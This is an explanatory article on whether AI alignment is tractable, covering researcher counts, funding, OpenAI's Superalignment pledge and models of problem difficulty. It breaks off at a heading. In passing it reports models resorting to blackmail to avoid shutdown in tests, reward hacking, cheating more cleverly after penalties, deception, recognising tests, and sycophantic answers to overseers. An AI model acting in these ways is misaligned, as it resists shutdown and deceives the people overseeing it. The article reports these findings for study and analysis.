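# Can AI alignment be solved as quickly as problems in other technical fields, and would more money and time help?

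## What does it mean to call AI alignment tractable?

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system try to do what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Alignment researchers disagree about whether the problem is "tractable". Some think it is an ordinary technical problem that has had few researchers and little money. Others think the methods that advance other fields work poorly on it, so more researchers and money would change little. Their answers depend on which problem they mean by "alignment" and what they think makes it hard.

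The word "try" separates alignment from competence. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), wrote in *What is the alignment problem?* (2022) that a system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. One of his examples is a customer service representative who does not answer a question. She may not know the answer, which is a failure of capability, or her employer may have told her to keep quiet, which is a failure of alignment from the customer's point of view. An outsider cannot easily tell which. AI researchers have the same difficulty, because to show that a model is misaligned, they must first show that it could have done better.

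Most of the systems in question are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in a vast body of human text, a stage called pretraining. They then adjust it with further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the model to give answers that the second program scores higher. With AI feedback, another model compares the answers, guided by written principles. Recent models also go through long reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where software can check the result.

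Developers train a model by rewarding samples of the behaviour they want, rather than writing that behaviour as code, and hope that it carries over to new situations. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023) describes two ways this can fail. In the first, called reward hacking, the reward is a poor measure of what people want, and the model learns to increase it without doing the job. In the second, the reward is right, but the model learns a different goal that also fits the training examples. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents trained to fetch a coin at the end of each level often ran to the end even after testers had moved the coin.

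### One word, several meanings

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines might take control, but sustained work on the problem began in the early 2000s with the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The phrase "AI alignment" appeared around 2016 in work by Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others, and university and company teams took it up over the next few years. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped to invent RLHF there. AlphaGo Zero, one of the leading AI systems of the 2010s, mastered Go by playing against itself. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* recounts that it was unclear how anyone would teach human values to such a program. Language models changed what researchers studied, because pretraining gives them some grasp of what people value. In 2022 OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT,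 a forerunner of ChatGPT, described models that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users". A year later the company set up a "Superalignment" team, with a fifth of the computing power it had secured, to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work.

Researchers today do not share one definition of alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three. Under "Task Reliability", a system is aligned if it does the task people give it. Under "Social Judiciousness", it is aligned if its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. "Takeover Avoidance" concerns what a powerful system is ultimately steering towards, and the main fear is that a system will hide its aims until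 people can no longer stop it.

Their main point is that work towards one of these can set back another. Reducing a model's false statements helps with misinformation but also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about takeover may not welcome without specific safeguards. Training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable improves its visible behaviour but may also teach it to hide what it is doing. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, such as filtering the training data, serve several aims at once. They argue from concepts and cited examples, and leave open how common or large the conflicts are in practice. Even so, their argument makes any total for "alignment spending" ambiguous, since some of the money may go to work that a person worried about takeover would consider neutral or harmful. The definition given at the start covers making present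 systems reliable and preventing takeover by stronger ones, but leaves out the social sense.

### Three targets

Even within that definition, "solving alignment" can mean three different things. The most modest is making today's models behave well. A more ambitious goal is aligning the next model well enough that researchers can trust its help, including with alignment research. The most ambitious is aligning a superintelligence. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, addresses this last version and bases its definition on two goals, avoiding loss of control over such systems and getting the main benefits of having them.

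Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) shows that how tractable alignment looks depends on which models need aligning. In tests during 2025, many leading models resorted to blackmail to prevent their own shutdown. Anthropic's researchers responded with fairly simple measures: example data, practice prompts and synthetic data for the program that scores answers. Leike reports that this kind of misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. By that measure, alignment looks very tractable. He is hopeful but less sure about the next model. He thinks an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do is in sight, but his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", those without a clear right answer, and he counts alignment research among them. He calls aligning superintelligence "an unsolved problem".

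The encouraging results in that essay come from a company's tests of its own models. The tests use automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the outcome. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure available. Models sometimes show signs of recognising that they are being tested, which could make the results look better than they should, though he estimates that the effect is small.

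Later events suggest that even the modest target, once met, will not stay met. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026). Christiano, in the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), said that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. That spring, the computer scientist Boaz Barak had argued more mildly in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

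Aligning the next model is treated as a separate goal because many researchers hope to use that model to reach superintelligence. The Superalignment plan, as Leike explained it on the podcast AXRP (2023), was to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and have it solve the rest of the alignment problem. Informed people disagree about the step from one model to the next. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), considers current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones, because people will have to oversee systems smarter than themselves. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job in December 2025, replied in the comments that each aligned model can help align its successor, which will be only slightly smarter. Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope, but he fears that a misaligned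 model could help design its successor and align it to itself.

### What "hard" can mean

Some problems are hard only because they are large. Thomas Kwa, in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), gives the example of a huge pile of trash in a back yard, where each dollar spent on hauling it away removes about as much as the last until the pile is gone. Some alignment work is like this, including writing test scenarios and reading transcripts of what models did.

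Kwa's contrasting example is teleportation. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on it, even though solving it would certainly have won a Nobel Prize, because they had no way to attack it. Doubling the budget of researchers in that position would pay for them to study neighbouring subjects in the hope of finding an approach. MIRI's researchers have seen alignment similarly. According to a commenter on Kwa's essay, Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, said that they saw no promising way to attack the core problem.

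Alignment may also be hard for a reason that doesn't apply to trash or teleportation, which is that researchers might be unable to tell whether a solution has worked. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares this with professional cycling's campaign against doping, during which Lance Armstrong looked unusually clean because he was so good at hiding his drug use. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) imagines an assistant that has learned in training that people mark down answers they dislike, as well as false answers when they notice them. Someone asks it whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, a question that no human expert can settle. It gives the answer its overseers would like to hear, and scores well. RLHF doesn't fix this, because the people who supply the feedback can't judge the answer.

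Tractability also depends on how much time is available, because a solution that takes twenty years would come too late if the deadline is five years away. Hubinger has written that if researchers only had to train away easily detectable misbehaviour, alignment would be about as hard as building the steam engine, and he would expect to succeed. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disagrees, arguing that even a problem that easy would probably end in human deaths unless governments and developers start to take the risk of extinction more seriously. The deadline is stricter if there is a "first critical try", the first time anyone uses a system that could cause irreversible catastrophe if its alignment has failed. Engineers normally learn from failures such as collapsed bridges, but they might not be able to after a failure of this kind. Garriga-Alonso doubts that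 any such point exists, since progress has been smooth and no single new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

How much money helps depends on what makes a problem hard. If the work mainly needs more labour, as haulage does, funders can easily hire more people. If an idea is missing, they can pay for more attempts to find it, but the odds of success are unknown. Where nobody can check the answer, extra research produces results of unknown worth unless some of the money goes into better checking. Against a deadline, money helps only to the extent that people can do the work in parallel.

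### Tractability, difficulty and neglectedness

Tractability is the amount of a problem that gets solved for a given increase in effort. The definition comes from a method for comparing charitable causes, which splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors. Kwa writes them so that the middle terms cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

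Tractability is one of three factors used to compare global problems, along with importance and neglectedness. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines it as the fraction of the remaining problem one would expect to solve if direct effort doubled. In 2017 the organisation gave 10 to 100% as typical of problems where progress is easy and about 1% where it is slow. For a danger such as misaligned AI, the natural measure is the fall in risk. To use invented numbers, if doubling effort cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, it would remove a tenth of the risk. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, makes this kind of claim when he tells Transformer that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try".

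Difficulty, unlike tractability, is the total effort or the kind of method that a solution requires. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* rates the difficulty of alignment on a ten-level scale, based on which technique would be enough to solve it. Human feedback is enough at level 2, and AI feedback at level 3. The middle levels require AI-assisted oversight and tools that read a model's internal workings. Level 8 requires a theory worked out in advance, and level 9 requires abandoning the present kind of AI. At level 10, alignment is impossible.

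We can estimate a problem's tractability without knowing how difficult it is. Suppose that a problem is equally likely to need 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000 units of effort (a log-uniform prior). Doubling the effort covers about 0.3 of a factor of ten, and the range spans three factors of ten, so each doubling across the range has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. Kwa takes 10% as his baseline and argues that few problems are more than ten times more or less tractable than that. A problem ten times less tractable would need roughly a thousand times the present resources for a 10% chance of success. He allows exceptions, including problems that have no solution even in theory and problems for which nobody has a plan of attack. Much of the debate about alignment is over whether it is one of these exceptions.

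An easy problem can also have low tractability. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If he is right, further alignment research can reduce that risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points. Garriga-Alonso gave a similar reason for leaving his job: he thinks current strategies will be enough, and saw "no point" in more speculative work. So people may expect another million dollars to do little either because they think alignment will succeed anyway or because they think it is hopeless.

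Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into a problem, whatever its importance. It tends to raise the value of an extra worker, since the first people into a field take the best opportunities, but on its own it is weak evidence that a problem can be solved. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Only a handful of institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about. 80,000 Hours also warns that a narrowly defined problem scores better than a broad one, as malaria does against global health. Similarly, stopping AI models from resorting to blackmail in tests would score better than aligning superintelligence. If a failure to align superintelligence is irreversible, a tenth of a solution may be worth nothing, so "10% solved" has to mean a 10% chance of solving the whole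 problem.

### Two opposed claims

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that far fewer people work on alignment than outsiders suppose, and that hardly any of them work on its core difficulties. He still thought "it's a solvable problem, if we get our act together". On this view, alignment is a young field short of staff and funds, so its slow progress so far doesn't show what a serious effort would achieve.

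The opposing claim is that alignment is a different kind of problem from those that effort has solved. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster, in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), that if humanity builds superintelligence with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". That view places alignment near the top of the ten-level scale. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, the usual methods of science make little progress at that level because techniques that work on weaker systems stop working on stronger ones. In that case, more staff and money would improve control of the weaker systems but not of the stronger ones.

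## How many people and how much money has alignment had?

Aschenbrenner based his claim that few people work on alignment on a figure of 300 researchers. In 2022, Stephen McAleese had also estimated that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 300 full-time workers, with about 100 more in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His September 2025 estimates were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. Nobody seems to have published a full recount for 2026. If technical staff kept growing at the 21% a year that he found, there would now be roughly 730.

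"AI safety" is broader than alignment, and McAleese's technical list includes work against misuse as well as misalignment. By his figures, about 120 of the 600 people work at groups that mainly do interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 100 work at three organizations that mainly test models (METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute). Only eight study "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems that MIRI used to work on.

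### How good is the count?

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, and found about 70 that do technical work. He used each one's website, LinkedIn pages and publications to make what he called an intuitive guess at staff numbers. For the broader non-technical organisations, he also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

The figures for earlier years are less reliable. To draw his growth curve, McAleese assumed that every organisation had always had its present staff, so the curve includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since it opened in 2010. A commenter who was around the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people in the world did such research then. The curve gave about 50, and McAleese agreed that this was too high. The assumption inflates any total of person-years worked so far and makes growth look slower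 than it was. The two estimates, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of about 26% a year, but part of that rise comes from better counting, because the second list includes organisations missing from the first.

Most of the other objections imply that the technical figure is too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, pointed out that McAleese's count covered people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. That leaves out many Chinese groups, and academics who do the same work under another label. He said his centre had about 18 technical FTEs, while the list gave 10. Other readers were surprised by how small the laboratory teams looked, at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. McAleese accepted that including staff who work on safety only some of the time could raise the total a good deal.

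One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years were higher in his second post than in his first, and inferred that the true current number might be 50 to 100% above his estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. This inference is rough, because McAleese attributed part of the revision to a change in his method.

The non-technical figure, by contrast, is probably too high. McAleese listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. McAleese said he could lower the number.

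The largest uncertainty is which company staff to count. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams' share of all staff at five large laboratories in a range from under 1% to under 5%. It also estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff "in some sense" do what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting a model's outputs after its main training until it behaves as intended. If most of them are missing from McAleese's list, adding them would nearly double his technical total. They should be counted if the aim is to make today's models behave well, but someone who cares only about superintelligence might count few of them.

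### Philanthropic money

Most of the money that outsiders can trace comes from philanthropy, and most of that comes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its funds come mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

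Manifund, a platform that makes small grants itself, compiled the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers thirteen funders. The totals in the last row are simple sums.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
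| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32M | about $138M |
| Sum | about $570M | about $1,850M |

These sums are rough, and some money is counted twice because a few of the funders give to each other. Coefficient's figure for 2025 is higher here than in its own account because Manifund adds together two of Coefficient's public funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that covers all its areas of interest. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its grants in this area by November 2026, and its programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. A safer estimate is that AI safety philanthropy will total between one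 and two billion dollars in 2026, with an unknown share going to alignment research.

Much of this money will also pay for work in later years. Coefficient's 2026 commitments include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress rather than working on alignment. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. So the billion-dollar year can't yet have had much effect on results, and the field's achievements so far mostly came from far less money.

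The field also depends on a small group of donors. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, on top of what he gives through Coefficient. According to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), nearly all the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and AI's growing prominence had brought in little money from new donors. One sign of change is that the money Coefficient directs on behalf of other donors more than doubled, to over $200 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, though that covers all its causes.

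Funding is now growing faster than staff. The sums in the table more than triple in a year, while McAleese found that headcount rose by about a fifth. Coefficient reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Training programmes may narrow the gap. One estimate is that AI safety research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than McAleese's total count for 2025, but it is unclear how many of them will find research jobs.

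### Governments and companies

Government funding for alignment is smaller and often mixed with private money. The clearest case is a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that the fund has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million each. Companies and foundations contributed alongside the British, Canadian and Australian governments. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

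When the Alignment Project launched in July 2025, the UK government quoted Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". The institute at first expected to take new applications in summer 2026 (UK AI Security Institute, *Our priority research areas*), but later announced that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. Irving now leads Resolution, whose single grant from Coefficient is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

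The institute has also recruited over 100 technical staff of its own, compared with McAleese's count of 50, though many of them test models for dangers other than misalignment. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. There is no reliable total for government spending on alignment.

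Companies give some money to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in 2023. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes one round of more than $5 million for 11 recipients. Not all of that round went to alignment work as most people define it. One recipient was building monitors to catch AI systems that scheme against their users, which would count, but another was working on detecting dangerous proteins. Manifund reports that the fund now appears to be winding down. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. That would be a large sum for this field, but the figure is NVIDIA's valuation of its own product.

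There is no public total for the laboratories' spending on internal alignment work. The closest figure in Arb Research's review is Google DeepMind's spending in 2024, £1.3 billion, which covers everything the company does but leaves out most of the cost of computing for its Gemini models. The laboratories employ many of the researchers and own the computers on which large experiments run, so the true total for alignment could be well above the philanthropic one.

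### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI once publicly promised its Superalignment team 20% of its secured computing power over the four years from July 2023. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that he particularly wanted to hire machine learning researchers who had done little alignment work before. In effect, the plan tested the view that alignment is short of ordinary resources such as computing power and researchers.

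The team lasted ten months. After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded it and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six unnamed people who knew the team's work, all of whom said that it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

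One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power in each of the four years, 5% of it a year, or very little until a large final instalment. Even under the most generous reading, the team's share would shrink as OpenAI added computing power, because the pledge referred only to what the company had in July 2023. If the total doubled every year, the team's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

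Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources traced the worst of the shortage to November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. According to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1 to 2%.

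OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. It later said it was still upholding the commitment, which it interpreted as covering safety work across the company. Critics replied that everyone had understood the promise to be for Superalignment. OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would settle the matter, so the 1 to 2% figure still rests on journalists' reporting, and the company's claim is unverified.

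After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work for future ones. By August, Fortune (2024) had reported that at least eight more researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman and several people who had worked on alignment.

The Superalignment team had about a fifth of its planned time and, according to the available reporting, perhaps a tenth of its planned computing power, so its end is weak evidence about whether alignment is tractable. It is better evidence that a company's pledge is a poor measure of the resources researchers will get, particularly when the company can redirect the same chips to its products.

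### How this compares with the rest of AI

In 2023 Aschenbrenner compared his estimate of 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers, a ratio of about 1 to 300. He guessed the second number by assuming that the whole field was at least three times as big as the 30,000 people who attended one large conference in 2021.

The ratio may not have improved since. A commenter on McAleese's count estimated that work on AI capabilities was growing by 30 to 40% a year, citing OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 and a doubling of machine learning papers roughly every two years. At that rate the wider field would have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7 between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's count of technical safety researchers doubled. Including the 500 people who do iterative alignment would roughly halve the gap, but still leave well over 100 other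 AI researchers for each person working on safety.

There is no agreed figure for alignment's share of AI papers, and any estimate depends heavily on what counts as alignment. Arb Research's review lists about 800 links for a single year, but it includes blog posts, where much of this field publishes, and leaves out misuse and most general testing of capabilities. A search for "AI safety" in journals would return quite different work. The trend is a little easier to judge. If machine learning papers double every two years, alignment papers have to increase by about 41% a year to keep their share, which is twice the rate at which McAleese found technical staff increasing.

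The ratio of safety funding to the largest technology companies' spending on data centres and chips is a poor measure of research effort, though people often make the comparison. Those companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so even the whole $1.85 billion in the table is less than 1% of their spending. But data centres last for years and mostly serve customers, while grants largely pay salaries. If the companies doubled their construction budgets, the ratio would halve even if the amount of alignment research stayed the same. The safety figure also omits the chips that alignment researchers inside the companies use.

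A fairer ratio compares one research budget with another. In 2024 Coefficient committed $168 million. Google DeepMind's £1.3 billion for the same year was worth about $1.66 billion, at $1.28 to the pound:

$168 million ÷ $1,660 million ≈ 10%

So the largest funder of AI safety committed about a tenth of what DeepMind spent, excluding most of DeepMind's computing costs. This ratio is also flawed, because it leaves out other safety funders and laboratories, and because DeepMind's budget includes the pay of its own safety researchers. But it is more than ten times the figure from the data-centre comparison, so a claim that safety gets "less than 1%" of AI spending needs to specify which spending is counted.

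## How long do hard technical problems usually take, and could this one be impossible?

Going by McAleese's counts, technical AI safety has had a few thousand person-years of work, and aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved. Whether that is discouraging depends on how long similar problems usually take. Paul Christiano argued in August 2019 that it was far too early to conclude the problem was hard.

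### Christiano's argument

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview by a group that researches the future of AI, Christiano drew on his training in theoretical computer science. He imagined generating algorithm problems at random, each asking for a step-by-step procedure that does a stated job. He expected many to be provably impossible. Of the solvable ones, he expected many to take a year of effort, and many of the others to take ten or a hundred years. He thought solvable problems rarely need a huge effort, especially when they can be stated cleanly. His example of a long-lasting problem was factoring (splitting large numbers into primes), though people have kept finding somewhat better methods for it.

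He concluded that a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is hard. He told the pessimists at MIRI that he had often got nowhere with a problem that was then solved after about ten years of effort. He added that hardly any serious solutions to alignment had been proposed yet, so there was no long list of failures to learn from.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this reasoning. Suppose that, of 100 clean problems, 40 are impossible, 20 need up to a year, 20 need one to ten years and 20 need ten to a hundred. After a year of work on all of them, 80 are still open, and the chance that any one of these is impossible has risen from 40% to 50%. After ten years, 60 are open and the chance is 67%. So early failure is only weak evidence about a problem's difficulty, as Christiano said, but ten years of failure is much stronger evidence, mainly that no solution exists. Seven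 years have passed since the interview, and the field is much larger, so the argument that its record is too short to be strong evidence is weaker than it was.

How much weaker depends on what a "year of effort" means, which Christiano did not specify. If he meant a year of one person's work, alignment passed a hundred years long ago. If he meant a calendar year of work by a research community, the sustained effort is a little over twenty years old, and very few people took part in the first half of that time.

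AI Impacts' summary of the interview gives two figures that are easy to confuse. They are "within 100 years" for algorithmic problems that are not provably impossible, and "10 years of effort" for technical problems that feel intractable at first. The first describes a whole class of problems, while the second comes from Christiano's memory of problems that he or others eventually solved. A month later, the interviewer, Asya Bergal, applied the hundred-year figure to "algorithmic or theoretical problems" in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (2019). That is a much wider class than the one Christiano had described in most detail.

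Christiano also made an exception for messy problems. He said that problems with messier statements are less likely to be impossible and more likely to need a lot of work. Alignment looks messy, since researchers still disagree about what the word covers. He nevertheless gave at least a one-in-three chance of solving it on paper before anyone built the dangerous systems. He warned that all his numbers were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if asked again.

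### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Christiano relied on experience rather than data, but mathematics offers some data because mathematicians record when someone poses a conjecture (a statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved) and when someone settles it. In 2014, researchers at AI Impacts collected the conjectures they found mentioned on Wikipedia, with both dates, and AI Impacts published the results in April 2020 after updating the list. The researchers treated open conjectures like living patients in a medical study, using a method that estimates survival times when some patients are still alive. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still open falls along an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, or "about 100 years" in round terms.

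According to that curve, mathematicians settle about 6% of conjectures in the first ten years and 45% in the first hundred. The curve also implies that a conjecture's age makes no difference, so one that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be settled in the next decade as a new one.

The conjectures are a very different sample from Christiano's, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict his, even though more than half of them last longer than a century and most presumably have an answer. A problem that someone solves in an afternoon rarely gets a name or a Wikipedia article, and many conjectures became famous because people tried and failed to solve them. Bergal points this out and adds two biases that could work in the opposite direction. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it, and recently solved ones are probably easier to remember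 too. The part of the curve for the longest-lived conjectures is also based on few cases.

It isn't obvious whether to compare alignment with famous conjectures or with a random sample of technical problems. Unlike the typical famous conjecture, it became well known because of its stakes, not because generations of researchers had failed to solve it. But as of 2026, it has remained unsolved through two decades of work, so we can no longer treat it as a randomly chosen problem either.

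The number of years a problem has been open is also a poor guide to how much people have worked on it. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In August OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by its model Astra, which solved three more Erdős problems (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Some old problems are solved quickly because hardly anyone had tried them. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says AI models are very good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit", but their scattered successes come among many failures that nobody reports. The half-life of 117 years comes from a period when people did this work by hand,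 and it may already be out of date for mathematics.

### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

A forecast based on effort avoids some of these difficulties. In *Prioritising under uncertainty*, a lecture at Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) presented simple models for problems whose difficulty nobody can guess even roughly. In the accompanying essay, he assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D, where spending D resources solves it completely and spending less achieves nothing. He treats D as deeply uncertain if no tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 person-years, seems more than about 30% likely to contain it.

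If someone's beliefs are spread that widely, then a graph of them over powers of ten has to be fairly flat. Cotton-Barratt simplifies it to a perfectly flat line between the lowest plausible difficulty, a, and the highest, b. This is the log-uniform prior that Kwa used. The chance of having solved the problem by the time total effort reaches x is the share of the range that x covers, measured on the logarithmic scale:

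chance of success by effort x = ln(x/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

Now suppose that people have spent z without success. Every difficulty below z is ruled out, so that part of the range goes and the rest is scaled up to total 100%. The part between z and x has length ln(x/z), and the whole remaining range has length ln(b/z):

chance of success by effort x, after failure up to z = ln(x/z) ÷ ln(b/z)

The chance that doubling the effort solves the problem depends on how many times larger the highest plausible difficulty, b, is than the effort so far, z, and not on the lowest plausible difficulty. If z is 10,000 person-years and b is 10 million, the chance is ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000, which is 0.69 ÷ 6.91, or 10%. If b is only 100,000, the chance is ln 2 ÷ ln 10, or 30%.

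The formula also assumes that a solution exists. If there is a probability q that none exists, every result has to be multiplied by (1 − q). The last column of the table uses q = 1/3.

| Highest plausible difficulty (b) | Success if effort doubles to 20,000 | Success if effort rises tenfold to 100,000 | Success if effort doubles, with a one-in-three chance of impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 person-years | 30% | 100% | 20% |
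| 1 million person-years | 15% | 50% | 10% |
| 10 million person-years | 10% | 33% | 7% |

The value of q should reflect the failures so far. In the example with 100 problems, q would be 67% after ten years, rather than the 40% at the start.

A starting figure of 10,000 person-years is probably too high for technical work alone. McAleese's two estimates of technical staff, extended backward and forward in time at the same growth rate, add up to between 3,000 and 4,000 person-years by the end of 2026. If z is 3,000, doubling the work done so far has a 9% chance of solving the problem when b is 10 million and a 20% chance when b is 100,000. These chances are lower than with z at 10,000 because more of the range remains, but the doubling would also take less than a third as much work. z would be even smaller if, as Aschenbrenner claims, hardly anyone works on the core difficulties.

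Nobody can measure b, the upper limit on difficulty, yet it affects the answer more than anything else in the formula. Someone who compares alignment with P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science, will choose a very large b. Cotton-Barratt also describes a version with no upper limit, called a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of the total work has the same chance of success however much work has already failed. This version replaces b with a number that sets how quickly the chance of extreme difficulty falls, which is just as hard to know.

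A commenter on the essay, which also appeared as *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, asked whether there is any evidence that real problems behave like this. The conjecture data offer a partial answer. If total effort on mathematics grows by a steady percentage each year, a Pareto distribution over effort becomes an exponential curve over calendar time, as in the AI Impacts study. If effort grows by 2% a year (an invented figure), it doubles every 35 years. With a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians would settle about 19% of open conjectures in those 35 years. This is roughly in line with the table, although other explanations could produce the same curve, and the sample has the biases already described.

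Cotton-Barratt's model fits alignment badly in some respects. It rules out difficulties below z only if people would have recognised success, and with alignment they might not. He also warns that nearly all the difficulty may lie in a single sub-question. Good progress on the others, such as getting present AI models to stop blackmailing people in tests, would then be only a small step towards a solution. And if a project includes a large amount of predictable work, any effort too small to complete that work has no chance of finishing the project. Testing every new AI model thoroughly may be work of this kind.

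### Arguments that alignment is impossible

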